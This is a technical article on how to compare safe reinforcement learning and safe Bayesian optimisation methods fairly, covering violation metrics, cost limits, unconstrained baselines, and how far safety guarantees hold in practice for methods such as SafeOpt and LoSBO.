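The researchers also calculated a cautious version of the ratio that penalises methods whose results vary between training runs. For every method, including SAC, it uses the average cost plus one standard deviation and the average reward minus one standard deviation. In a task where the car has to press buttons, SAC-GAIL had the better ordinary ratio, 0.68 against 0.64 for SafeQIL, but SafeQIL had the better cautious ratio, 0.39 against 0.34. They named SafeQIL the best method there. That verdict depends on standard deviations that are very uncertain because they come from three runs.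 SafeQIL's cost on this task was 70 with a standard deviation of 73.

### Violations during training and violations in a row

All of these rules can give the same score to a method that was safe throughout training and one that only became safe at the end. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also measure cumulative violation:

cumulative violation = the average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0) / d,

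where C(t) is the policy's cost after t training steps. Suppose the limit is 25 and a policy has a cost of 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 after that. It is 50 over the limit for a fifth of the time, which averages 10, so its cumulative violation is 10 / 25 = 0.4. The later period under the limit doesn't make up for the earlier excess.

They also measured how quickly each method learned, using the average reward throughout training as a fraction of the best final reward. Among the four algorithms they compared on the easiest level, P3O was the most efficient on average, with 0.59 against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian. But it also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. On a task where a humanoid robot has to walk without exceeding a speed limit, P3O exceeded the cost limit of 25 by an average of more than 25, yet its final cost was 19.3. The final score is enough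 if training takes place in a simulator, but violations during training can hurt people if the robot learns in a real building.

The timing of violations within an episode can matter too. A robot arm that touches a person on 25 nonconsecutive steps has as many violations as one that presses against the person for 25 steps in a row. Researchers can distinguish them by reporting the longest run of unsafe steps, which is 1 in the first case and 25 in the second.

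Li and colleagues point out that a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in danger during the next few steps, so long runs of violations are likely in practice. Most episodes may therefore have few violations while a small number have very many. The average alone can't distinguish this from a moderate number in every episode, so a careful report also gives the number of violations in the worst episodes.

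### Comparing methods at equal safety

Researchers can avoid combining reward and violation rate into one score by comparing methods at about the same violation rate. Most safe methods have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, such as the cost limit or a penalty weight. Researchers choose a target violation rate, adjust each method until its measured rate is close to the target, and compare rewards. As with any tuning, they should then measure both reward and violation rate again on new episodes.

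If no setting matches exactly, researchers can interpolate. Suppose a method earns a reward of 76 at a safety cost of 20 and 84 at a cost of 30. Its reward at a cost of 25 is probably about 80, so a rival that earns 78 at that cost is slightly worse.

An experiment by Wagner and colleagues shows how matching methods on safety can change a conclusion. Their method has a setting, the safety bias, which is the minimum fraction of the largest possible cost reduction that each training update must achieve for its step size. The method uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They tried two ways of estimating how good each action was, one based on the rewards that followed and one that also used a trained neural network. With a safety bias of 0.75 for both, the version without the network was safer and earned less reward. When they raised the other version's safety bias to 0.8, the two had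 similar safety and similar reward. The earlier difference arose because the same setting didn't make the two versions equally safe. Wagner and colleagues could then choose the version without the network because it needed much less computation.

Li and colleagues applied a similar check to a baseline called PPO-BT. Both PPO-BT and their own method, PbCRL, learn a cost function from people's judgements about which of two episodes is safer and whether each is acceptable. In a task where a robot drives to a goal, with a true cost limit of 20, PPO-BT earned a reward of 24.26 at a cost of 26.97, and PbCRL earned 23.41 at 18.50. PPO-BT's extra reward might have come from taking more risk, so the researchers retrained it with stricter limits of 18, 15 and 10. Its cost fell, but they report that its balance of reward and cost remained worse than PbCRL's. They add that an engineer may not be able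 to set a suitably stricter limit, because the true limit is hidden in people's judgements. That is a good reason to prefer PbCRL in practice, but stricter limits are still suitable for a comparison, since the researchers know the true cost.

Two methods with the same safety cost can still differ in reward because one is better tuned. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, a robot pushed a block to a goal. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 25.3 with the default settings, while FOCOPS earned 50.3, both at a cost of just under 25. When the researchers reduced a setting that is unrelated to safety and controls how far each update can change the policy, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 81.2, overtaking FOCOPS, and its cost was again just under 25.

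### Comparing whole curves

Matching shows which method is better at one level of safety. To compare methods at many levels, researchers can train each with several settings and plot reward against safety violations. One method is clearly better if its curve is higher at every level of violations.

The curves may also cross. Suppose a new method scores 60 with 5 violations and 80 with 25, while a baseline scores 50 with 5 violations and 90 with 25. The new method is better for someone who can accept only 5 violations, but the baseline is better for someone who can accept 25. A single summary, such as the area under each curve, would hide the crossing and could favour a method that is better only at violation levels nobody would accept.

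Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. So the reward lost per unit of cost reduction depends on where the limit is, and an estimate made between 25 and 35 would be too low for someone who needs a limit of 15.

Wagner and colleagues traced a curve for SB-TRPO by varying the safety bias from 0.6 to 0.9. Reward fell almost linearly as the safety probability rose. They report that the baselines usually fell below this line or had negative rewards. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one setting, but each baseline is still represented by a single point, and one that falls below the line with its default settings might reach it with others.

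Curves take a lot of computation because each point requires several training runs. With four methods, five settings and ten runs each, a study needs 200 runs per task. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor and would take nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. Such long computing times help explain why most papers report single points.

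### How the choice of limit changes the result

Most scoring rules that use a safety limit treat it as fixed, but researchers usually choose it. If the limit is very loose, the task doesn't test safety. On the easiest level of CRAX, unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit of 25 on two tasks, one where a humanoid must stay below a low ceiling and one where a two-legged walker must avoid hazards on its path. The results on those tasks differ only in reward. PPO won the ceiling task and a harder version of the walking task.

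A limit of zero creates a different problem for Lagrangian methods. Because cost can't be negative, the penalty can never fall, even if it is so large that the agent stops attempting the task. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they set a limit of zero for all their baselines because they wanted policies with no violations. They also trained the baselines with a limit of 15 to check whether the zero limit had caused their poor results. On the easier tasks, the baselines became much less safe and earned little more reward. On the harder ones, they earned modestly more but were clearly less safe. These results support the original conclusion, although limits between 0 and 15 might have suited some baselines better.

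Li and colleagues used different cost limits for different tasks, from 5 for robots that had to respect a speed limit to 40 for a robot that had to press buttons among obstacles. With these limits, PbCRL had the highest reward among the safe methods with a learned constraint in five of the six tasks. A uniform limit of 20 would change the result in four of the six. In two of the speed-limit tasks, PPO-BT would pass, with costs of 5.58 and 5.89, and it earned more than PbCRL in both. In the button task, PbCRL had a cost of 37.51, and only RLSF, a very cautious method, would pass, with a return of −2.01. In a task where the robot pushes a box, no method would pass, as even RLSF had a cost of 20.05. The published ranking therefore holds only for the limits in the study. This calculation doesn't predict the results of training the methods for a limit of 20, because they might have done better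 with that training.

Ideally, researchers should take the limit from the application, for example the number of hours a motor can run hot before it fails. Simulated tasks rarely have such a limit, so researchers should choose one before comparing methods and repeat the comparison with at least one stricter and one looser limit.

### Where an unconstrained baseline fits

An unconstrained baseline can always appear in a table that reports reward and cost separately, or as a reference point on a plot of reward against cost. Neither use requires judging whether it did better or worse overall than the safe methods.

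A baseline with no safety guarantees can compete fairly under a weighted sum of performance and violations if the weight reflects a real price. If each violation costs a warehouse 50 dollars in broken goods and each delivery earns 100, a reckless robot is the better choice when its extra deliveries earn more than its extra violations cost. Without such a price, the researchers decide the result when they choose the weight.

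Safe reward doesn't require a limit on violations or a weight for them, so it applies to an unconstrained baseline in the same way as to any other method. A low score shows that the baseline is unsuitable for the job, but not that it learns poorly, because it was not trained to avoid violations.

Ranking by reward under a safety limit is a poor test of an unconstrained baseline. The baseline usually exceeds the limit and is excluded however well it learned, and if it stays within the limit, the task isn't testing safety. The percentage ratio can't rank the baseline because its drops in cost and reward are measured against itself, so both are zero. With regret, an unconstrained baseline can score below zero if the reference is the best setting a safe method can reach.

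A baseline can distort other methods' scores if its reward is used to scale them, even if the baseline itself isn't ranked. Tomilin and colleagues excluded PPO when they chose the best final reward for their measure of learning speed. On the humanoid speed task, PPO got a reward of 5,376 at a cost of 1,153, while PPO-Lagrangian got 2,443 within the cost limit. Dividing by PPO's reward would have made PPO-Lagrangian's safe policy look less than half as good as it could be, although much of PPO's extra reward probably came from walking faster than the limit allowed.

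Researchers can compare a safe method with an unconstrained baseline at equal safety by loosening the safe method's limit until its cost equals the baseline's. They can't adjust the baseline instead because it has no setting for caution. In the example at the start, they would retrain the safe methods with a limit of 60. A method that then earned 105 would have a better learning rule than the baseline at that level of risk, while one that earned 85 would still be behind even when allowed to break the constraint as much as the baseline did.

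## May one study keep the constraint in one domain and remove it in another?

A study may keep the safety constraint in one domain and remove it in another if a difference between the domains justifies it. Li, Toussaint and colleagues used a safety constraint when they tested active learning on engine and fluid-system tasks, but not on airline passenger numbers, which contain no unsafe settings. Treating domains differently becomes a problem if readers can't tell which version of a method produced which number, or if researchers choose the version after seeing the results.

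In *Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization*, Schrum and colleagues (2020) tested one method on brain stimulation and on a damaged aircraft. They reported large gains and high safety in both, but what the largest gain means depends on whether they kept the safety constraint when measuring it.

### One method for a brain and an aircraft

Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes to treat conditions such as seizures that drugs can't control. The best settings depend on each patient's anatomy and the position of the electrodes. Surgeons look for good settings by trial and error, and a bad one can trigger a seizure. A learning algorithm would have to find the best setting in few trials without causing harm.

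The simulation in Schrum's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, starts from measurements on six rats. Each rat received a memory score at different stimulation settings, based on how well it recalled where objects were. The researchers fitted Gaussian processes to resampled versions of these data to create many "digital twins", simulated rats that differ from one another. The learner trains on a population of twins, then has to find the signal amplitude that gives a new twin the highest memory score. A score below zero counts as a harmful side effect, such as a memory deficit or a seizure.

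In the aircraft task, damage has changed how a simulated plane responds to its controls. The learner has to work out the new dynamics in flight, and a bad action could put the plane in a state it can't recover from. A state counts as safe here if the plane can return from it to a region around stable flight.

The method plans its next actions with the same rule in both tasks. In simplified form, it chooses the actions that maximise

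w · Q + (1 − w) · p, with p at or above a minimum set by the user.

Q is the expected information, as estimated by a neural network trained on many similar systems. p is the probability that the system will be back within a set distance of a known safe state after a fixed number of steps, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The rule therefore accounts for safety twice, as a minimum and as a bonus for exceeding it.

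Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minimum for p is 0.90. Action A has Q = 0.80 and p = 0.92, and action B has Q = 0.70 and p = 0.99. When w is 0.5, A scores 0.860 and B scores 0.845, so the planner chooses A. When w is 0.3, A scores 0.884 and B scores 0.903, so the planner chooses B. At either weight, the planner would reject an action with p = 0.85, however informative it was, because its p is below the minimum.

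This rule lets the system leave the safe region temporarily if it can probably return. Most of the methods described so far are stricter and require every query to be safe. The looser rule suits an aircraft, which can bank steeply and then level out. It suits a brain less well, because a seizure has already done its harm by the time the brain returns to a safe state. Schrum and colleagues' 97% safety figure for the brain task is the likelihood of ending in a safe state, which is not necessarily the likelihood of avoiding every harmful state on the way.

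### Different baselines for different tasks

In the brain task, the preprint's baselines included a Bayesian optimisation method that earlier researchers had developed for this kind of stimulation. In the aircraft task, they included two rules for learning how a system behaves. One picks the actions whose results the model is least certain about, and the other those that differ most from actions already tried. Changing baselines between the tasks made sense because a surgeon needs the best setting and a pilot needs an accurate model of the whole damaged plane.

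The change also affected how far the baselines accounted for safety. The rule that favours unfamiliar actions comes from *When Your Robot Breaks* (Schrum and Gombolay, 2019), which developed probabilistically safe ways for a damaged robot to learn its altered dynamics. The aircraft task therefore included a baseline designed with safety in mind, while the Bayesian optimiser in the brain task only looked for the best setting. Even if the new method kept its constraint in both tasks, the brain comparison would have a constraint-kept design and the aircraft comparison would be closer to an equal-constraint one.

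Schrum and colleagues left out MAML, a well-known method that trains a network on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from little data, because it doesn't account for safety or use active learning. The lack of safety would be a weak reason on its own, since they included the Bayesian optimiser, which also had no safety constraint. The lack of active learning is a better reason, because MAML doesn't choose which data to collect and so can't be compared with methods that do unless someone adds a query rule. A version of MAML with random queries could still have helped to show how much of the new method's gain came from training in advance on related systems, which both methods do, and how much came from choosing good queries.

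In the aircraft task, the new method gained 46% to 49% more information than its baselines. It had an 87% chance of being able to return to a safe state while it gathered information, and a 99.9% chance when the researchers set it to maximise safety. If a plane made five exploratory manoeuvres, each with an independent 87% chance of a safe return, it would get through all five only about half the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 99.5% of the time. But a planner that maximises safety puts little weight on gathering information, so the 46% to 49% gain may not hold at the 99.9% setting.

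### Which version earned the 58%?

In the brain task, Schrum and colleagues reported that their method gained 58% more information than Bayesian optimisation. They also reported that it reached a safe final state 97% of the time while losing 15% of its information gain. The preprint does not state whether the 58% includes this loss.

The following hypothetical calculation sets the Bayesian optimiser's score to 1.00 and treats the 15% as a share of the method's gain when its constraint is removed.

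| | If the 58% came from the constraint-off version | If the 58% came from the constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| New method, constraint off | 1.58 | 1.86 |
| New method, constraint on | 1.58 × 0.85 = 1.34 | 1.58 |
| Lead over Bayesian optimisation with the constraint on | 34% | 58% |

In the first case, a surgeon who needs the constraint would get a lead of 34%, and nobody should quote the 58% next to the 97% because no single version achieved both. In the second case, the surgeon would get the full 58%. The researchers could then have advertised the 86% lead with the constraint off, but did not.

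Schrum's thesis offers indirect evidence. It reports the same 58% lead, in a table that gives each method one score for information and one for safety. (The middle column here comes from the thesis's description of the baselines.)

| Method | Used the safety constraint? | Expected information | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | yes | 1.58 | 97% |
| Diversity rule | yes | 1.12 | 90% |
| Learned rule with hand-designed features | none described | 1.07 | 88% |
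| Bayesian optimisation | none described | 1.00 | 86% |
| Uncertainty rule | yes | 0.80 | 97% |
| Bayesian optimisation with a pretrained model | none described | 0.43 | 83% |

The preprint's 58% probably comes from the constrained version, because the 1.58 and the 97% are in the same row and the planning rule in the thesis always includes the safety minimum. But the thesis appeared three years after the preprint, and the matching number doesn't prove that both results came from the same runs.

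The 15% loss is also ambiguous because it could depend on whether the researchers switched off the safety terms after training the network that estimates Q or retrained it without them. Schrum trains this network with the safety rule in place, so it learns which queries are informative among those the planner tends to allow.

If the constrained reading is right, the thesis supports a stronger conclusion than the 58% alone. The new method gained more information than the Bayesian optimiser and was also safer, so it does better on any score that increases with both. The thesis also fixes the preprint's mismatch between the two tasks. Schrum gave the diversity and uncertainty rules the same safety constraint and ran them on the simulated rats, so that part of the comparison is between equally constrained methods.

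The constraint didn't make these methods equally safe, though. The planner relies on probabilities predicted by its model, while the table reports measured safety, and the two can differ where the model is wrong. Measured safety was 90% for the diversity rule and 97% for the uncertainty rule. The new method's lead over the uncertainty rule, which matched it on safety, was 98%. But the uncertainty rule was a weak baseline that gained less information than the unconstrained Bayesian optimiser, and its results varied a lot. In her list of contributions, Schrum instead gives the 41% lead over the diversity rule, a more cautious choice because that rule gained the most information of the five baselines.

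### What a violation in a simulator means

Many standard test problems have no safety measure, which is a good reason to drop the constraint there. Researchers who invented a measure would also be deciding how hard the task is. Dropping the constraint and making claims only about unconstrained learning is more honest than adding an arbitrary threshold.

Another common reason is that a violation in a simulator hurts nobody. This reason is sound when the learner will actually do its learning in the simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains robots entirely in simulation and then runs them on real hardware with no further practice. A simulated robot can fall over without harm, so nothing needs to restrict it while it learns, but the finished policy has to stay within its cost limit the first time it controls the real robot.

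They build on domain randomisation, a standard technique that trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, for example with different friction or motor strength. An engineer can require the average cost across these versions to stay within the limit. The real robot may still exceed it, because averaging hides the bad cases and because no version matches reality exactly. As, Qu and colleagues prove a bound of the form

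real cost ≤ average simulated cost + allowance for simulator error,

where the allowance grows with the gap between the next state that the simulator predicts and the one that would really follow. Nobody can measure this gap without data from the real robot. SPiDR therefore estimates it from how much several versions of the simulator disagree, and adds the disagreement to the cost during training:

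training cost = cost + k · disagreement,

where k sets how cautious the policy should be.

To take an invented example with k = 10, suppose that three versions predict that a walking robot's next speed will be 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The variance of these predictions is 0.04, so the step incurs an extra cost of 0.4. If they predict 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, the extra cost is only 0.001. A policy that has to keep its total training cost low learns to avoid steps of the first kind. (The actual method adds up the variances of all the quantities that describe the robot's state.)

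If the penalty is large enough to cover the simulator's real error, a policy that meets the limit on training cost also meets the original limit on the real robot. The proof does not cover performance. The penalty rules out some policies, so the robot may avoid places where the simulators disagree, even if those places are rewarding and safe in reality.

In their tests of SPiDR, As, Qu and colleagues moved policies from one simulation to another, on tasks that included Safety Gym and a race car, and from simulation to two kinds of real robot. They report that SPiDR met its safety constraints in both settings. On the real robots, it matched or outperformed ordinary domain randomisation, which often failed to meet the constraint. Because the finished policy has to meet a safety constraint both in simulation and on the robots, both sets of results can support the claim that a policy trained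 in one system stays safe in another.

The simulated rats, by contrast, stand in for patients who would be connected to the device while the learner chooses its settings. A simulated seizure represents one that the same choice could cause in a clinic. An experiment that drops the constraint because no real animal is harmed no longer tests what the simulation is meant to test. The same applies to the damaged aircraft, since a real plane would have to learn its new dynamics in the air.

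Researchers sometimes need to remove the constraint on the search but keep it on the final answer. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) distinguishes its own problem from an earlier one in which the optimiser has to meet an unknown constraint but may try unsafe settings while it searches. Design work in a simulator is often of this earlier kind. An engineer can let a hundred simulated versions of a bridge collapse as long as the chosen design stands.

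### When the unsafe baseline could break the hardware

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, SafeOpt-MC, tunes the parameters of a flight controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. It has to fly the quadrotor to find out how good a setting is. Several safety measurements, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, must all stay at or above zero.

The original SafeOpt treated safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two because a controller can perform well and still be unsafe. For example, a controller that reacts very strongly to errors may follow its path closely on average, yet overshoot and exceed the limits on its control inputs. This controller would pass a safety test based only on average tracking error.

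The search starts from a seed set of controller settings, which may perform poorly and which an engineer can often get from a simulation or from experience. The safety requirement covers the whole series of flights. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the search tuned the quadrotor's controllers automatically while respecting the constraints with high probability. It also applied what it had learned about the controller at one flying speed to other speeds.

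An ordinary Bayesian optimiser may try settings that make the vehicle fail. A crash is expensive and also spoils the comparison. If the tenth setting destroys the quadrotor, the search ends there unless the researchers repair the vehicle and continue, so the optimiser's score depends on that decision. Researchers therefore have good reason to test only safe methods in the air. But they then can't measure how much the constraint reduces performance, because nobody knows what an unrestricted search would have found on that vehicle.

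Simulating the same vehicle can partly make up for the missing hardware runs. The researchers can run the safe method, its constraint-off version and the unconstrained baseline in the simulator, and then fly only the safe method. The simulated runs show how much performance is lost to the constraint in simulation, and the flights test whether the safe method works on the real vehicle. The performance loss on the real vehicle remains unmeasured, and a table of results should mark the missing hardware runs as not attempted instead of filling them with simulated numbers.

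Using real hardware is not by itself a sufficient reason to leave out a risky baseline. Ordinary domain randomisation has no safety guarantee and often failed to meet the constraint, but As, Qu and colleagues still ran it on real robots. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when a robot breaks the constraint. Researchers can often set the limit well short of real danger, for example by counting a violation when a robot crosses a line two metres from a wall. The baseline can then break the constraint many times without hitting anything. If a person stops the robot at the line, the baseline also loses any reward it would have earned afterwards, as plain DDPG did in the spaceship tasks. The report therefore has to state the stopping rule.

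### Picking the better-looking version in each domain

A reason that sounds good after the results are in may not be the reason for the choice. Suppose that researchers run their method with and without its constraint in two domains and find these leads over the baseline (the numbers are invented):

| | Constraint kept | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 5% | 40% |
| Domain 2 | 30% | 10% |

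The constraint lowers the lead in domain 1 but raises it in domain 2, which can happen when a constraint keeps the learner close to the reward. Averaged over both domains, the lead is 17.5% with the constraint and 25% without it. Researchers who remove the constraint in domain 1 and keep it in domain 2 can report an average lead of 35%. Both leads in that average are real measurements, but neither version of the method achieved that average. The researchers could also defend each choice afterwards, perhaps by pointing out that domain 1 is only a simulator and that domain 2 involves a fragile machine.

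Like extra tuning, picking the better result can create a lead by chance. If both versions perform the same as the baseline in every domain and random error gives each measured lead a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of two independent leads averages about 5.6 points. If both versions are compared with the same baseline runs, the errors in the two leads are correlated and the average is closer to 4 points.

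Testing in more domains leaves this bias in place and makes the false lead look more convincing to a reader who doesn't know about the selection. With 16 domains and independent errors, the average lead would still be about 5.6 points, but its standard error would be only about 2 points.

Even without any selection, an average over unlike comparisons has no clear meaning. The 58% and 46% leads in Schrum and colleagues' preprint average 52%, but the brain task measures how much the learner improves its estimate of the best setting, while the aircraft task measures how much it improves its model of how the plane responds. The methods it is compared with also differ, and the safety constraint may have been kept in one comparison and removed in the other. Averaging the 97% and 87% safety figures would have the same problem, because safety means a score that stays above zero in the brain task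 and a plane that can return to stable flight in the aircraft task. Schrum and colleagues avoid this problem in their abstract by reporting the two domains separately.

### Deciding before the results are in

The best protection is to write down, before any runs, a rule for when the constraint stays on. A reasonable rule would keep the constraint wherever a violation would cause harm in the method's intended use, including in simulations of that use. It would remove the constraint where the data contain no measure of safety, and allow violations during training if training will only ever happen in a simulator. Under this rule, the constraint stays on for the simulated rats, the damaged aircraft and the quadrotor, and comes off for the airline passenger numbers. A robot that learns entirely in simulation may fall during training but must satisfy the constraint afterwards.

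The rule should also specify how cautious each method will be. With a method like Schrum's, researchers can keep the constraint but set w so high, and the safety minimum so low, that the constraint rarely changes a decision. Choosing these values separately for each domain after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing between the versions with and without the constraint.

Where both versions can run without risk, researchers should report both. In a simulation this usually takes one more set of runs per domain, and it shows readers how much performance the constraint sacrifices as well as the method's lead over the baseline. For the brain task, the thesis's table needed only one more row, for the method with its constraint off. A score near 1.86 in that row would confirm that the 58% figure is for the constrained version and already includes the 15% loss. If the baseline can take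 a constraint too, researchers can run the full two-by-two design.

A study's summary should report each gain with the safety figure from the same version at the same settings. For the aircraft, that would mean giving the information gain at 87% safety and, separately, the gain that remains at 99.9%. Researchers who want averages can compute one for the domains with the constraint on and another for those with it off, as long as the scores within each group measure the same thing. If a group has only one domain, they can report that result by itself.

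## What is a safety guarantee worth when the baseline rarely fails either?

A safety guarantee is a proof that violations will stay below a stated probability or amount if stated assumptions hold. A figure such as "97% safe" or "zero violations" only describes past runs. When only the new method has a guarantee but neither method broke the constraint in a handful of runs, those runs can't show that the guarantee adds nothing, although that could be true. They don't confirm the proof either, because researchers often test a slightly different algorithm from the one in their theorem.

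### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a method breaks the constraint in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate it leaves open is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Clean runs | The violation rate could still be as high as |
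|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |

A baseline that never breaks the constraint in five runs might still break it in almost half of its future runs. The same is true of a new method, so we can't conclude from five clean runs of each that they are equally safe.

Five runs per method can't easily show a difference in safety. If the baseline has a violation in one run and the new method has none, that run was equally likely to come from either method, assuming their true violation rates are equal. The baseline would need violations in four of its five runs, with none for the new method, before chance became an unlikely explanation. With equal rates, all four bad runs would come from the baseline about 2% of the time, compared with 8% for three bad runs.

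The number n must count independent runs. If a robot takes 1,000 safe steps in one episode, they don't count as 1,000 independent runs, because each step starts where the last one ended. The runs must also resemble the intended use. Three hundred runs without a failure on one machine, each with different measurement noise, are strong evidence about that machine but weak evidence about any other.

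### When the theorem describes a different algorithm

GoOSE, the add-on that checks an unsafe optimiser's suggestions, has a proof that every setting it tries is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability that the user chooses. The proof relies on a lower bound for the safety measurement at each setting,

μ(x) − β · σ(x),

where μ and σ are the model's prediction and uncertainty, as in GP-UCB, and β sets how cautious the bound is. In the theorem, the multiplier on σ is

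B + 4s · √(g + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here s describes the measurement noise and g is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided. B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the safety function, a number that is larger for functions that change more sharply. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that the model can represent.)

Turchetta and colleagues set β to 3 in all their experiments, which they say ensures safety in practice and allows more efficient exploration than the theoretical value. The theorem also requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast safety can change between settings. Because this constant is hard to estimate for an unknown function, they used only the model's confidence intervals to decide what was safe.

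The change in β is large. Their one-input test functions were random draws from a Gaussian process on a grid of 200 points. Such a function typically has a norm of about 14, the square root of 200, so the theorem would require a multiplier above 14. If the model predicts a safety reading of 2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, a multiplier of 3 gives a lower bound of 0.5, and the learner is allowed to try the setting. A multiplier of 14 lowers the bound to −5, which rules the setting out.

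A multiplier of 3 is reasonable for these functions. If the model's assumptions match the process that generated the functions, an interval of three standard deviations contains the true value at any single setting 99.7% of the time. But the theorem guarantees that every setting tried during the run is safe, and this holds for each function that meets the theorem's assumptions, rather than on average over randomly drawn functions.

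So the experiments test a close variant of the guaranteed algorithm, and its safety has to be judged by how often it violates the constraint, as with any baseline. The main paper reports regret for these runs but no violation counts. Even if none of the 40 runs with one input or the 10 runs with two inputs had a violation, the true violation rates could be as high as 7% and 26%, respectively.

Turchetta and colleagues also gave their simulated Mars rover a safety margin. The rover can climb slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. This kind of margin can prevent real accidents even where the theorem doesn't apply, and an engineer could add the same margin to a baseline without a guarantee.

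### How often the shortcut fails

GoOSE is not unusual. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined SafeOpt and its relatives and found that, to their knowledge, every implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They argue that this invalidates the guarantees, and they measured the effects.

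The experiment ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with an RKHS norm of 10. The table scales final performance so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
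| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The first row shows why small studies can miss the problem. A researcher who ran SafeOpt with β = 2 once on each of 10 such functions would see no violations about two times in three, and with 40 functions, about one time in five. In the text, Fiedler and colleagues emphasise the 28.6%, which they present as the result for one generated function. According to their table, it is the worst of the hundred results, so it shows how badly the shortcut can fail rather than its typical performance.

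In the second and third rows, β is calculated from a valid formula, and only the norm that the researchers entered differs. With the true norm, there were no violations in a million runs. With a quarter of the true norm, violations returned. The formula was supposed to keep the violation rate below 1%. The average rate happened to stay under that limit, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times higher than the limit.

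Setting the norm far too high isn't a good solution. When it was set to twice the true value, more than two thirds of the runs never started, because the learner's uncertainty was too large for it to classify anything new as safe.

The million clean runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 100 functions. By the formula above, as many as 3% of such functions could still cause failures. The proof adds to this evidence by covering those functions too.

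In the table, using the true norm instead of β = 2 lowers final performance by 6.3 points and avoids a violation in 3.95% of runs. The guarantee is therefore worth having if a violation is worse than losing about 160 points of performance, which is 1.6 times the gain from the safety threshold to the best setting. A crashed quadrotor or an injured patient is easily that bad, but a failed run that an engineer can restart may not be.

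Fiedler and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare the guaranteed version with the rule-of-thumb versions, because they solve different problems. If researchers find a suitable β by trial and error, the trials may include the violations that the method is supposed to prevent. If they pick β from experience, the result is cautious optimisation without a hard safety requirement. This is a fair reason not to name an overall winner, but the numbers can still help an engineer decide whether a hard requirement is worth imposing.

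*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that this shortcut, a fixed β, is currently more popular in the wider field than the values that theory suggests, which can lead to too much exploration. That comparison concerns ordinary optimisation, where a poor β only makes the search less efficient, whereas in SafeOpt β also determines which settings are treated as safe.

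### Replacing one assumption with another

The guaranteed version of SafeOpt needs the RKHS norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from what engineers usually know about a machine. Their own method, LoSBO, doesn't use the norm to decide what is safe. After measuring a value y at one setting, it treats another setting as safe if

y − E − L · distance ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold, E is a limit on the measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. This is the same reasoning as in the earlier examples where the safety margin could fall by at most 1 per unit, except that LoSBO first subtracts the largest possible measurement error.

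If E and L are correct, LoSBO never breaks the constraint, whatever the Gaussian process predicts. The model only chooses among safe settings, so researchers can tune β freely. The separation matters because a mistaken model can undermine SafeOpt even with the correct norm. When Fiedler and colleagues told the algorithms that the functions varied over distances four times longer than they really did, safety violations reappeared. (They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% on the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one figure must be wrong.)

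LoSBO had the best final performance in the table, which suggests that a guarantee doesn't have to reduce performance. But the researchers calculated each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%, which engineers can't do. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and the researchers suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter account for control engineers, suggests getting the slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, and leaves it to practitioners to judge each case. A wrong slope limit would void the guarantee, just as a wrong norm does. But an engineer can say whether a motor's temperature could plausibly rise by 5 degrees per volt, and has no comparable intuition about an RKHS norm.

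Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, disagree that this solves the problem, because they consider the Lipschitz constant about as hard to estimate as the norm. They instead estimate the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) also does. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, ranks them by norm and uses a norm near the top of the ranking as its estimate. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can only make the result more cautious.

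The norm estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions. On a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries with an assumed norm of 1 and was too cautious to find the optimum with an assumed norm of 25. The new method found the optimum without making any unsafe queries.

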